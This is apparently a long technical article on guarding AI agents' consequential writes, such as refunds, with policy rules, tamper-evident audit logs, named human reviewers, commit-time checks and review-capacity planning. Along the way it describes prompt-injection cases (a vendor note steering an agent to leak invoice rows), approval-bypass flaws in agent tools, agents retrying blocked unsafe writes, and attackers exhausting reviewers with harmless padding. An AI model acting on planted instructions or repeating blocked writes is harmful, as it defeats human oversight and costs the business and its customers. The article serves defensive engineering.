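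The researchers also used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check their violation counts on 160 writes. Its results differed from those of the hand-written rules on 77. According to the records, the model had the facts wrong in 30 of these. In four cases it classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The hand-written rules were wrong in three, and nearly all the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy. The sample over-represented violations, so these counts don't give a general error rate. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary program can compare two times correctly with very little computation.

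*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares several guards on the same airline benchmark, with agents running on the stronger GPT-5.4. ToolGuard is fixed code generated from the policy. PolicyGuard calls a model at each write, and PolicyGuide, the paper's own design, calls one throughout the conversation.

| Guard | Tasks where the agent should refuse, handled correctly | Tasks with a permitted change, completed |
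|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard's fixed code prevented most forbidden changes but halved the share of permitted ones that agents completed, which shows that a guard can have a low violation rate and still refuse a lot of work. Both model-based guards avoided that loss. The test had only 50 tasks, each run four times, and ToolGuard is one set of rules among many, so the result doesn't show that rules in general are too strict.

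PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Before each of the agent's replies, a model identifies which step the conversation has reached and gives the agent its next instruction. The model authorises a write only once the conversation has reached the right step. The benefit was greatest in telecoms support, where the order of the steps matters most. The share of telecoms tasks that agents completed in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. On a smaller set of these tasks, the model did much worse when it had only the policy text instead of the graph, so the graph accounts for much of the gain.

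However, the tested version intercepts only the first unauthorised write after each user message. It sends the agent guidance, then stops intercepting until the user's next message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and repeats the write, the write goes through. This is reasonable for coaching a cooperative agent, but a gateway in front of a payment provider would have to keep blocking unauthorised writes.

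### Letting the model report and the rules decide

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model more narrowly. The system describes each proposed action with a fixed set of records, each of which can take only a few values. Ordinary software fills in most of the records that come from structured data, such as whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted email. Fixed rules, rather than the model, then decide on the action.

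The rules have three layers. The first limits each task to the tools and resources it needs, the second forbids certain actions in every task, and the third requires a further step when something is uncertain. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, harmless runs and past failures, and an administrator confirms them before use.

Because the records have a limited number of values, a program called Z3 can search every combination for a mistake. Let *r* be a combination of records, *v* a decision, *P* the policy and *A* a safety requirement. Z3 looks for a case in which

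*P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*),

meaning that the policy produces the decision and the decision breaks the requirement. The requirement might be that no payment goes to an account taken from an untrusted email. If Z3 finds such a case, the rules need correcting. If it finds none, the policy satisfies that requirement for every possible combination.

The proof covers the records but does not show that they are accurate. If the model wrongly reports that an attacker's account number came from the user, the rules will correctly process a false fact. Zhang and colleagues accept that this step relies on the model's reading, but argue that a narrow question leaves less room for error than an open judgement about safety. They report that fewer attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and that the agents could still do their work.

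The shop should probably use rules to check amounts, order numbers, dates and approvals, and a model to read the complaint and report whether it mentions further damage. If the model's report raises doubts, a refund that the rules allow can be held. The model shouldn't be able to release a held refund or override a refusal, because the message it reads may come from an attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in December 2025. It recommended safeguards outside the language model that limit what a system can do, because filters can't reliably keep malicious text away from the model.

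### What the audit record must contain

After an incident, the shop needs to know why the gateway made each decision. SAFR specifies a log that the system can only add to, and in which anyone can detect later changes. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint computed partly from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. According to Boksic, each SAFR entry includes the envelope as submitted, the mandate (what the agent was authorised to do), the outcome, the rules applied, the basis for the outcome, and the time spent at each stage.

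For the held $900 refund, the shop could record the following.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Caller | The agent's registered identity and the customer on the ticket |
| Request | A $900 refund on the lamp order, with the card to be credited |
| Task | The ticket number, medium risk, and the $1,000 outer limit |
| Facts and their sources | A price of $60, from the order record, and a moderate damage estimate |
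| Rules | The version of the policy and each rule that applied |
| Decision | Hold, with the reason and the time taken |
| Result | The reviewer's name and decision, and the payment provider's confirmation if the money goes out |

The sources matter because a decision can follow the rules and still depend on a false fact. A refund can also be permitted but never sent, which is why the last row matters.

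NIST, the US standards institute, sets similar requirements for federal computer systems in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. An audit record must show what kind of event occurred, when and where, what caused it, how it ended, and who or what was involved. The catalogue also includes controls for least privilege and for protecting logs from unauthorised changes. NIST wrote these controls for all kinds of computer systems, so they don't cover recording the agent's task or the source of each fact, and a company has to add those itself.

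The log should include refused writes as well. In Yu and colleagues' tests, refused calls never reached the simulated airline, so the 226 refusals appeared only in the gate's log. Without that log, nobody could have checked whether the refusals were justified. The entries should leave out passwords and keys in case an agent can read the log.

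## Holding a write for a named reviewer

The $900 refund may wait hours for a decision. Meanwhile, the gateway must keep the request unchanged and ensure that only someone entitled to approve the refund can release it. The refund moves through the states below, and the gateway logs each change.

| State | What it means for the refund | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has requested it and no money has moved | Held |
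| Held | The gateway has stored the exact call and asked a reviewer | Approved, rejected or expired |
| Approved | A verified reviewer has accepted that call for a limited time | Sending, expired or refused |
| Sending | The final check has passed and the approval is used up | Executed or failed |
| Executed | The payment provider has confirmed the refund | Nothing further |
| Rejected, expired, refused or failed | This request is over | A new request, with a new decision |

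### Storing the exact call

The gateway stores the tool, order number, amount and card, along with the facts behind its decision, such as the $60 price. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company agents, saves the complete call and runs the saved copy after approval, so the agent cannot change the amount to $9,000.

Several products have run something other than what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about faults, now fixed, in the agent programs OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what ran, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the run. For example, one product showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents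 of an approved script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is in other products.

Some approvals are broad by design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that LangChain, a framework for building agents, and ChatGPT Actions tie an approval to the tool instead of the exact command. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its software kit for agents, describes an option to approve a tool for the rest of a run. If a reviewer used that option to approve one $900 refund, every later refund in the run would be approved too. The shop shouldn't offer it for tools that move money.

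In *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, an approval permits only one call, with exact inputs. A failed call still uses up the approval, which prevents double payments when nobody can tell whether the first attempt went through. ToolFence's reserved uses also prevent such double payments.

A reviewer who thinks a $500 refund is fairer should be able to change the amount. The gateway then treats the $500 refund as a new call with its own fingerprint, and the reviewer approves that call.

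### Choosing who decides

The reviewer should be the person responsible for whatever the write would change, such as the owner of the data for a deletion or the owner of the money for a refund. In the shop, the support manager controls the refund budget, so the $900 request goes to that manager. A message that could lose the shop a customer should go to whoever looks after that customer. If a write affects two owners' property, both should approve it.

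The policy should name the reviewer, as each tool's policy does in *Agent-First Tool API*. If the agent chose the reviewer, a planted instruction could make it pick someone careless.

The gateway also has to verify who approved the write. In Santos-Grueiro's design, approvals come directly from a trusted service, and the agent can pass on an approval's identifier but can't create one. The sample code in Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* takes the approver's name as an ordinary input, and its example button always sends the name "admin". This is enough for a demonstration, but a developer who copies the code has to add the identity check. In the IETF Internet-Draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which is a proposal and not a standard, a verified user signs the exact authorisation so that another organisation can check the approval later.

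When the stakes are high, neither the agent nor the person who set the task should be able to approve a write alone. The agent can't approve its own writes for the same reason it can't relax its own limits. The person who set the task wants it finished and may have believed the same false complaint. They may also be committing the fraud themselves. For example, an employee could open a ticket for a friend, have the agent request $900, and approve it. The support manager had no part in opening the lamp ticket, so one approval is enough for that ticket.

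A second reviewer is worth the delay if a write is both large and hard to reverse, or changes who may approve other writes. For the recall, the manager who attached the list of 400 orders also set the task, so someone in finance should approve the $8,000 as well. An open-source toolkit described by Microsoft (2026) can require a minimum number of approvers, called a quorum. Cloudflare's sample for multiple approvers rejects a second approval from the same user, which is useful only if the gateway has verified the users' identities.

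A one-person company can't separate these duties. It can still delay a dangerous write after approval, which gives the owner time to reconsider.

### When nobody answers

If nobody responds in time, the gateway should refuse the write. Otherwise an attacker could get a refund through by requesting it on a public holiday.

One of Cloudflare's examples waits seven days, then lets the developer escalate the request or reject it automatically. Another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. The shop could remind the support manager after four hours, ask a deputy after 24, and let the request expire at the end of the second working day. Escalation only changes who is asked, so the refund stays on hold. Staff can still issue urgent refunds themselves.

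The approval needs its own expiry time. The shop's gateway sends a refund as soon as the manager approves it, so a few minutes is enough, but an approval for overnight maintenance has to last longer. Surapani and colleagues point out that an authorisation can remain valid after its task is finished, so the gateway should also cancel unused approvals when a ticket closes. They also warn against very short lifetimes, because frequent requests tire reviewers and encourage them to grant broad, lasting approvals.

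### Approval in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Permission policies* documents the approval flow in Managed Agents, a service for running agents that is still in beta. A company can set each tool to run automatically, to ask every time, or to let Anthropic's server evaluate each call. Tools connected through MCP ask every time by default. If the shop's refund tool were one of these, the $900 refund would proceed as follows:

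1. The service publishes an event that contains the refund tool's name and inputs.
2. The session pauses and lists the calls that need a decision.
3. The shop's software shows the refund to the manager and sends back the event's identifier with "allow" or "deny".
4. If the answer is "allow", the tool runs. If it is "deny", the agent receives a rejection with any explanation the shop has supplied.

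The confirmation in Managed Agents ties the reviewer's decision to one call. The session waits indefinitely, and the documented confirmation contains no reviewer's name, expiry time or second approval. The shop has to add most of the other rules itself, which it could do by putting its own gateway between Managed Agents and the payment provider.

The automatic setting is unsuitable for the lamp refund because, like RATION and ToolFence, it would treat a customer's message as a trusted request if the shop passed it on as one. Anthropic advises companies to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let such a customer run without review.

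A policy change also doesn't reach sessions that are already running, because they keep the tool settings they started with. If the shop changed the refund tool from automatic to ask-every-time at noon, a session started that morning would keep sending refunds without asking.

### What can change after approval

Suppose a colleague refunds the $60 price from the staff screen while the $900 request is waiting. If the $900 then goes out, the customer receives $960. The finance team might also lower the refund limit to $500, or the manager might withdraw the approval. In each case, the approved call is identical to the stored one, so comparing fingerprints would not reveal the problem.

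Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain's standard approval step with five models working on simulated support tickets. In these tests, a relevant fact changed after the model had requested a write but before the write ran. All 28 affected writes went ahead without valid authority. An added check at the point of the write blocked all 28 in the matching runs. The models could not have prevented these writes, because none had a turn between the change and the execution.

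Agents make fewer unauthorised writes when they are told about a change in time to act on it. In a separate test, the instructions allowed a write only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised write in 25 of 36 changed tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero. But a change can still come after the agent's last turn, too late for a notice to help.

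*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the agent's authority a version number that rises whenever that authority changes. The enforcement point refuses a write authorised under an earlier number. The same method works for policies and records, but it blocks writes even when the change was harmless.

### The commit guard experiments

A commit guard is a check made at the moment a write takes effect. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several commit guards on a PostgreSQL database in September 2026. They used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, under 11 conditions. In most conditions, another program changed the data just before the write. Some of these changes made the write unsafe, but others, such as an update to an audit field, did not.

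Each row shows 3,520 trials, scripted so that each change came at the worst possible moment. For a check made beforehand, that was between the check and the write.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% |
| Conditions checked beforehand | 45.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% |
| During the write: nothing in the system has changed | 0.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
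| During the write: this record has not changed | 0.0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| During the write: the required conditions still hold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Record locked, then checked and written | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Authorisation checked beforehand in another service, the rest during the write | 9.1% | 0.0% | 74.4% |

Checking beforehand did no better than not checking. The 9.1% arose when someone revoked authority after the separate service had approved the write. The figure equals one trial in 11, so it presumably comes from the one condition in which this happened. The lock produced safe outcomes most often because the other program usually had to wait for the write to finish.

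These percentages don't estimate ordinary failure rates. When changes arrived at random times, the check made beforehand let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, and the separate authorisation check at most 0.5%. But those checks ran immediately before the write. In one test with 16 other programs making changes, acting on information 0.3 seconds old without any check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. A shop's orders change far less often, but a manager may take hours to approve a refund, so the gateway shouldn't rely on facts it gathered when it first held the request.

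The "record has not changed" guard also needs a version number from a reliable source. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The models, all small, sometimes wrote the wrong number, and it occasionally matched the record's new version. There were no unsafe writes when the system used the number it had recorded itself.

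Even the best guards can miss a condition that nobody has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover, and the guard that checked the required conditions let all five through. In one, an approval expired after the agent had read it. The guard checked that the approval existed but not that it was still valid.

Another hazard arose when the agent was deleting a file while another program was recording in a second table that it needed the file. Adding a check of that table to the delete command wasn't enough, because the command could miss a record that the other program was still saving. The unsafe deletion happened in all 100 trials with this timing. It stopped once both programs had to lock the file's own record before proceeding.

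### A guard for the refund

The facts about the refund are also spread over several tables, so a lock suits it. When the manager approves, the gateway could take these steps:

1. Start a transaction and lock the order, the approval, the refund policy and the agent's permissions.
2. Refuse if the approval has expired, been withdrawn or been used, or if its fingerprint doesn't match the stored call.
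3. Refuse if the order already has a refund, the limit is now below $900, or the agent may no longer send refunds.
4. Otherwise, mark the approval as used and the refund as "sending", then commit the transaction.
5. Send the refund to the payment provider with the approval's number as an idempotency key, which tells the provider to treat repeated requests as one.

The staff screen must also lock the order before it issues a refund, or a colleague could issue a $60 refund during the check. If the provider doesn't reply, the gateway can repeat step 5 with the same key without paying twice. A withdrawal after step 4 is too late to stop the payment.

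A single approval must pass all the tests. Suppose one manager approves the refund, and the customer then changes the complaint. A second manager approves the refund based on the new complaint but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still active and the second matches the current complaint, so a gateway that checked these facts separately could send the money with no valid approval. Santos-Grueiro built a similar case to test for this mistake, and proved that requiring one complete approval prevents it if the services that issue approvals are honest and give each one a unique identifier.

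If another service stores the approvals, the gateway can't lock them in its own transaction. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit that the approval service issues for one exact write and that the data system uses up as it makes the write. The reservation can outlast a withdrawal. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write can happen up to

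τ + 2ε

after the service issued the reservation. A ten-second reservation therefore leaves the manager unable to stop the refund for slightly more than ten seconds, and a shorter one reduces this period but is more likely to expire before the write runs. In tests with 16 simultaneous requests for different records on one cloud machine, 95.5% finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds.

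The final check itself is fast. In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) measured an average of 3.22 milliseconds for a prototype that checks data, evidence, policy and authority together.

### While the agent waits

An agent can work on other tasks while it waits for the reviewer. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives a number for the pending request and an estimated wait, then carries on working until the system notifies it of the decision. The shop's agent could tell the customer that a manager is reviewing the claim and move on to another ticket.

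However, the shop's agent shouldn't act as though the money has gone out. In an example from He and Yu, an agent records "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the write then fails, the agent continues from a false belief. They propose that the database save a receipt together with the write, and that the agent update its beliefs only when it has the receipt. The shop's agent should likewise wait for the payment provider's confirmation before telling the customer that the refund is on its way.

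If the manager takes two days to respond, the agent's software may change in the meantime. OpenAI advises developers to store a version number with a paused run and resume it with the matching version. The gateway should apply the current policy even if the agent resumes on older software.

### What a rejection should tell the agent

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different messages after a guard had blocked a write that was no longer safe, then counted how often the models retried it.

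| What the agent learned | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The record's version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agent current information and telling it that a condition had failed. The last step, from 5.2% to 1.6%, was smaller than the five-point minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful difference. The guard would have blocked the retries anyway, but each one wastes time and could create another request for a reviewer.

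It also helps to tell the agent what it may do instead. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents lost permission to publish to production, but their instructions told them to use staging if that happened. Agents running on three commercial models used staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

A manager's reason may not be suitable to share with the customer, particularly if it mentions suspected fraud. The shop should log the internal reason and send the agent a separate one that it can repeat to the customer.

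In the lamp case, the manager approves the $900, but the final check finds the colleague's $60 refund and blocks the payment. The agent should learn that the order already has a $60 refund, that the approval depended on there being none, and that the $900 request is closed. The shop's policy allows only one refund per order, so the manager has to permit a second in the ticket system. The agent can then propose the remaining $840, and the gateway holds it for a new approval.

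## How well human reviewers judge held writes

The final check on the $900 refund ensures that the money goes out only as the manager approved it, but not that the manager was right to approve it. A reviewer can approve a bad write or reject a good one, and holding writes is worthwhile only if both mistakes are fairly rare. None of the studies below measured professional staff reviewing an agent's database writes, so their results apply only partly to the shop.

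### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In it, 80 unpaid volunteers approved or rejected actions that an agent proposed while handling email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged 12 actions, six of them harmless and six that broke the user's instructions. This produced 960 decisions, 240 for each screen.

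In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

| What the screen showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
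|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log screen, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

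For the invoices, the last screen displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The statement didn't include a verdict, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging the same information better also helped. After adjustment, volunteers with the linked screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad actions than those with the log. The true difference is probably between 19.7 points fewer and 3.8 points more (95% credible interval).

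The linked screen made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such actions with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of files, and suggest showing each step.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad actions. In practice, far fewer than half of requests would be bad. If ten of every 1,000 held writes were bad and reviewers made mistakes at the same rates as these volunteers, they would approve two or three of the bad writes and reject about 140 of the 990 good ones. People who seldom see a bad request may also become more likely to approve requests, which this experiment couldn't show.

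The statements on the linked screen were always correct, but a real system has to work them out from its records. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations. With gaps in the records, it detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 without the gaps. A reviewer who trusts a statement that sounds certain but is incomplete might do worse than one who reads the log, so the screen should also show what the system couldn't determine.

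For the $900 refund, the manager's screen should show the customer's complaint, the lamp's $60 price, any earlier refund on the order and the card to be credited. A sentence above the buttons could say that the refund is $840 more than the lamp cost, and that the only evidence of a scorched table is the customer's message.

### Approval fatigue

The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes, but a manager may review refunds every day for months. Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests less carefully after seeing many of them. The longest record of how people's decisions change comes from programming, where reviewers judge proposed code changes, called pull requests. They can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment.

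Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise between the first and second halves was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, but 28% approved less often.

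The researchers checked several other explanations. The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so later ones were probably not much easier to review. When they modelled each reviewer's decisions using both experience and calendar date, experience predicted approval and the date added little. This evidence is limited, because a reviewer's experience always increases with the date. A comparison with human programmers is more persuasive. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose.

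Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of declining care, but the agents were updated during the study, which may have improved their code and left less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, nobody can tell whether the reviewers missed more mistakes or had fewer to find. Programmers can also test a pull request before accepting it and reverse it later, which they can't do with a refund.

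Some users stop reviewing altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, without review. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough, and six reports involved both problems. One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

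Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the hundreds of prompts that a session can produce, which is plausible. But 105 out of 290 isn't a failure rate for review, because users rarely report bad actions that they noticed and rejected. Most of these users were also supervising agents on their own computers. A company can prevent its staff from switching off holds, but they may still approve requests without reading them.

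If reviewers do tire, holding more writes could let more bad ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action after *n* reviews is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

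Turan applied this model to 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. With *C* at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the gateway held everything, compared with 42% when it held 64% of the actions. An attacker could also tire the reviewer by hiding a bad action among harmless ones. When the gateway held 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it held 26%, the attack had no chance of success until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

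No person took part in this simulation, and Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The conclusion that holding everything is worse follows largely from that choice. The simulation shows how over-reviewing could cause harm, but it doesn't justify copying the 64% at the shop.

### When reviewers disagree

A reviewer's approval is also less informative if another equally careful person would have rejected the write. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, then measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

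κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of labels that match, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two reviewers each approve half of all requests, they will agree half the time by chance. If they agree on 76% of requests, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.52.

Turan's reviewers also scored 0.52, usually described as moderate agreement, but they were language models that Turan instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some disagreement was inevitable because their instructions called for different attitudes to risk, and the score doesn't measure how often people disagree.

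People did not agree much better in *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026). Three computer science students judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent might act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, was 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should choose. All three chose the same response in only 79 scenarios. The scenarios included files, purchases and messages, but the students had no company policy to apply and no responsibility for the result.

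The students were also fairly tolerant of actions that went beyond the task. In eight of the 12 scenarios where the user hadn't asked for the proposed action, most of them would have let the agent proceed. A support manager might likewise approve a useful-looking change to another order. This is another reason for the gateway to refuse forbidden writes before a manager sees them.

Written criteria should help with the remaining judgements. The shop could require a photograph and a repair estimate before anyone approves compensation for damaged property. It could then have two managers independently review some of the same claims, and rewrite the criteria where the managers often disagree.

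### How many reviewers fifty agents need

Suppose the shop grows to 50 agents, each making 20 writes an hour, and the gateway holds 10% of those writes for review. At three minutes each, the 100 reviews an hour would take five hours of work, so six reviewers would be busy 83% of the time.

Requests still have to wait when several arrive together. The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, estimates the delay. Let λ be the number of requests an hour, μ the number one reviewer can handle in an hour, *c* the number of reviewers, and *a* = λ/μ. The probability that a request has to wait is

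*P* = *B* / (Σ *aᵏ*/*k*! + *B*), with *k* running from 0 to *c* − 1 and *B* = (*aᶜ*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*),

and the mean wait is

*W* = *P* / (*c*μ − λ).

Here λ is 100, μ is 20, *c* is 6 and *a* is 5. The probability of waiting is 0.59, so the mean wait is 0.59/20 of an hour, or about 1.8 minutes. The table shows how quickly this changes with the share of writes held.

| Writes held | Reviews an hour | Time the six reviewers are busy | Mean wait before review |
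|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 67% | 0.4 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 83% | 1.8 minutes |
| 11% | 110 | 92% | 4.7 minutes |
| 12% | 120 | 100% | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

A seventh reviewer would bring the wait at 12% back to about 1.8 minutes. A small policy change can therefore overload a team that seemed to have time to spare.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three minutes, and that no request leaves the queue early. It also assumes that all six reviewers are always available and that any of them can take the next request. This last assumption fails if each request goes to a named reviewer. If the requests were divided evenly among six reviewers with separate queues, the mean wait would be 15 minutes for the same total work. Letting several named people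 share responsibility for one kind of write avoids much of this delay.

Agents also produce requests in bursts. The six reviewers usually receive 100 requests an hour and can handle only 20 more. If the gateway held all 400 recall refunds separately, they would need about 20 hours to clear the backlog.

The three-minute review time is an assumption. The volunteers in the screen experiment typically took 16 to 39 seconds, and at about 36 seconds a review, two people could handle 100 requests an hour. But those volunteers approved many bad actions, and a compensation claim probably takes longer to check. If the average rose to 3.6 minutes, six reviewers would be fully occupied even with 10% held. Each would handle about 17 requests an hour. A reviewer who tired after 25 requests, as in Turan's example, would then start missing bad writes after an hour and a half.

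### The McKinsey figure

Human review may cost more than running the model. An opinion piece in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, reports that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a banking customer service agent. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, who wrote the piece, attributes the figure to the consultancy McKinsey.

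The source is McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which gives the same range for "a customer service task in banking" and puts the cost of processing text with the model at 20% to 25%. It doesn't explain how many banks or agents the range covers or how McKinsey calculated it. The percentages describe one kind of task and leave out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so they aren't shares of an AI system's total cost.

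McKinsey also expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. One run can contain many writes, so this range isn't directly comparable with the shop's 10%. Like the capacity calculation, though, it suggests a company could need a substantial review team.

### Holding fewer writes

The cheapest way to shorten the queue is to stop holding writes that reviewers add little to. A review is worth its cost if

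*p* × *q* × *L* > *R*,

where *p* is the chance that the write is bad, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss it would cause and *R* is the cost of the review. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $36 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $1.80, and the reviewer catches three-quarters of bad writes. Reviewing a $20 refund then pays only if at least 12% of such refunds are bad. For a $900 refund, the figure is about 0.27%. This leaves out the cost of delays and mistaken rejections, which would raise both figures, and assumes that a bad refund loses the full amount.

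Automatic refusals also keep clear violations out of the review queue. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions automatically, one agent carried out forbidden actions in six of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and another in seven, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest sending a person the cases where the monitor lacks evidence. Reviewers' judgement is most useful in those cases, but they are also likely to be the hardest to judge.

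### Grouping writes

One decision can also cover several writes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes, much as Cordon does, until the user reviews them together. It still asks the user immediately before the agent reads a sensitive file. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with their usual controls (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them.

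The tests didn't measure whether people would notice a harmful change in the final list. A reviewer who approved the recall's 400 refunds together could easily miss one to the wrong customer. The gateway should group only writes of the same kind and separately show any refund that doesn't match the recall list, such as one for $200.

### Sampling and seeded test cases

SAFR's "observe" outcome lets easily reversed writes through and flags them. The shop could review a random sample of these writes instead of every one. If 1% of status changes are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Sampling shows whether a type of write is going wrong, but it doesn't stop individual mistakes, so it doesn't suit large refunds.

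The shop can check whether reviewers are paying attention by adding seeded test cases to the queue. These are realistic bad requests that the gateway will never carry out, even if a reviewer approves them. They measure how often reviewers approve bad writes, which ordinary approval rates don't measure. They might also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests less rare.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers approve five of 20 seeded requests, their true approval rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The tests also add work, and five an hour would lengthen the mean wait in the 10% example from 1.8 to 2.7 minutes. The tests should resemble the difficult cases, such as an attachment with a forbidden history, because reviewers may catch every obvious fraud and still miss those.

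Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and examining long runs of approvals by one person. None of the researchers above tested rotation, sampling or seeded cases, so a company would need to measure the effects itself.

### Review by a second model

A second language model could examine writes before a person does. Its value is hard to measure if the company sends it only suspicious writes, because those would go wrong more often anyway. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Knowing When to Intervene* by deciding at random, for each proposed tool call, whether a reviewing model would check it first.

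The researchers tested customer service agents running on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 in a simulated shop, with 2,280 runs for each agent. A more capable model, GPT-6 Luna, acted as the reviewer and received the shop's policy, the conversation and the proposed call. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The researchers then compared how often the agents completed their tasks after reviewed and unreviewed calls.

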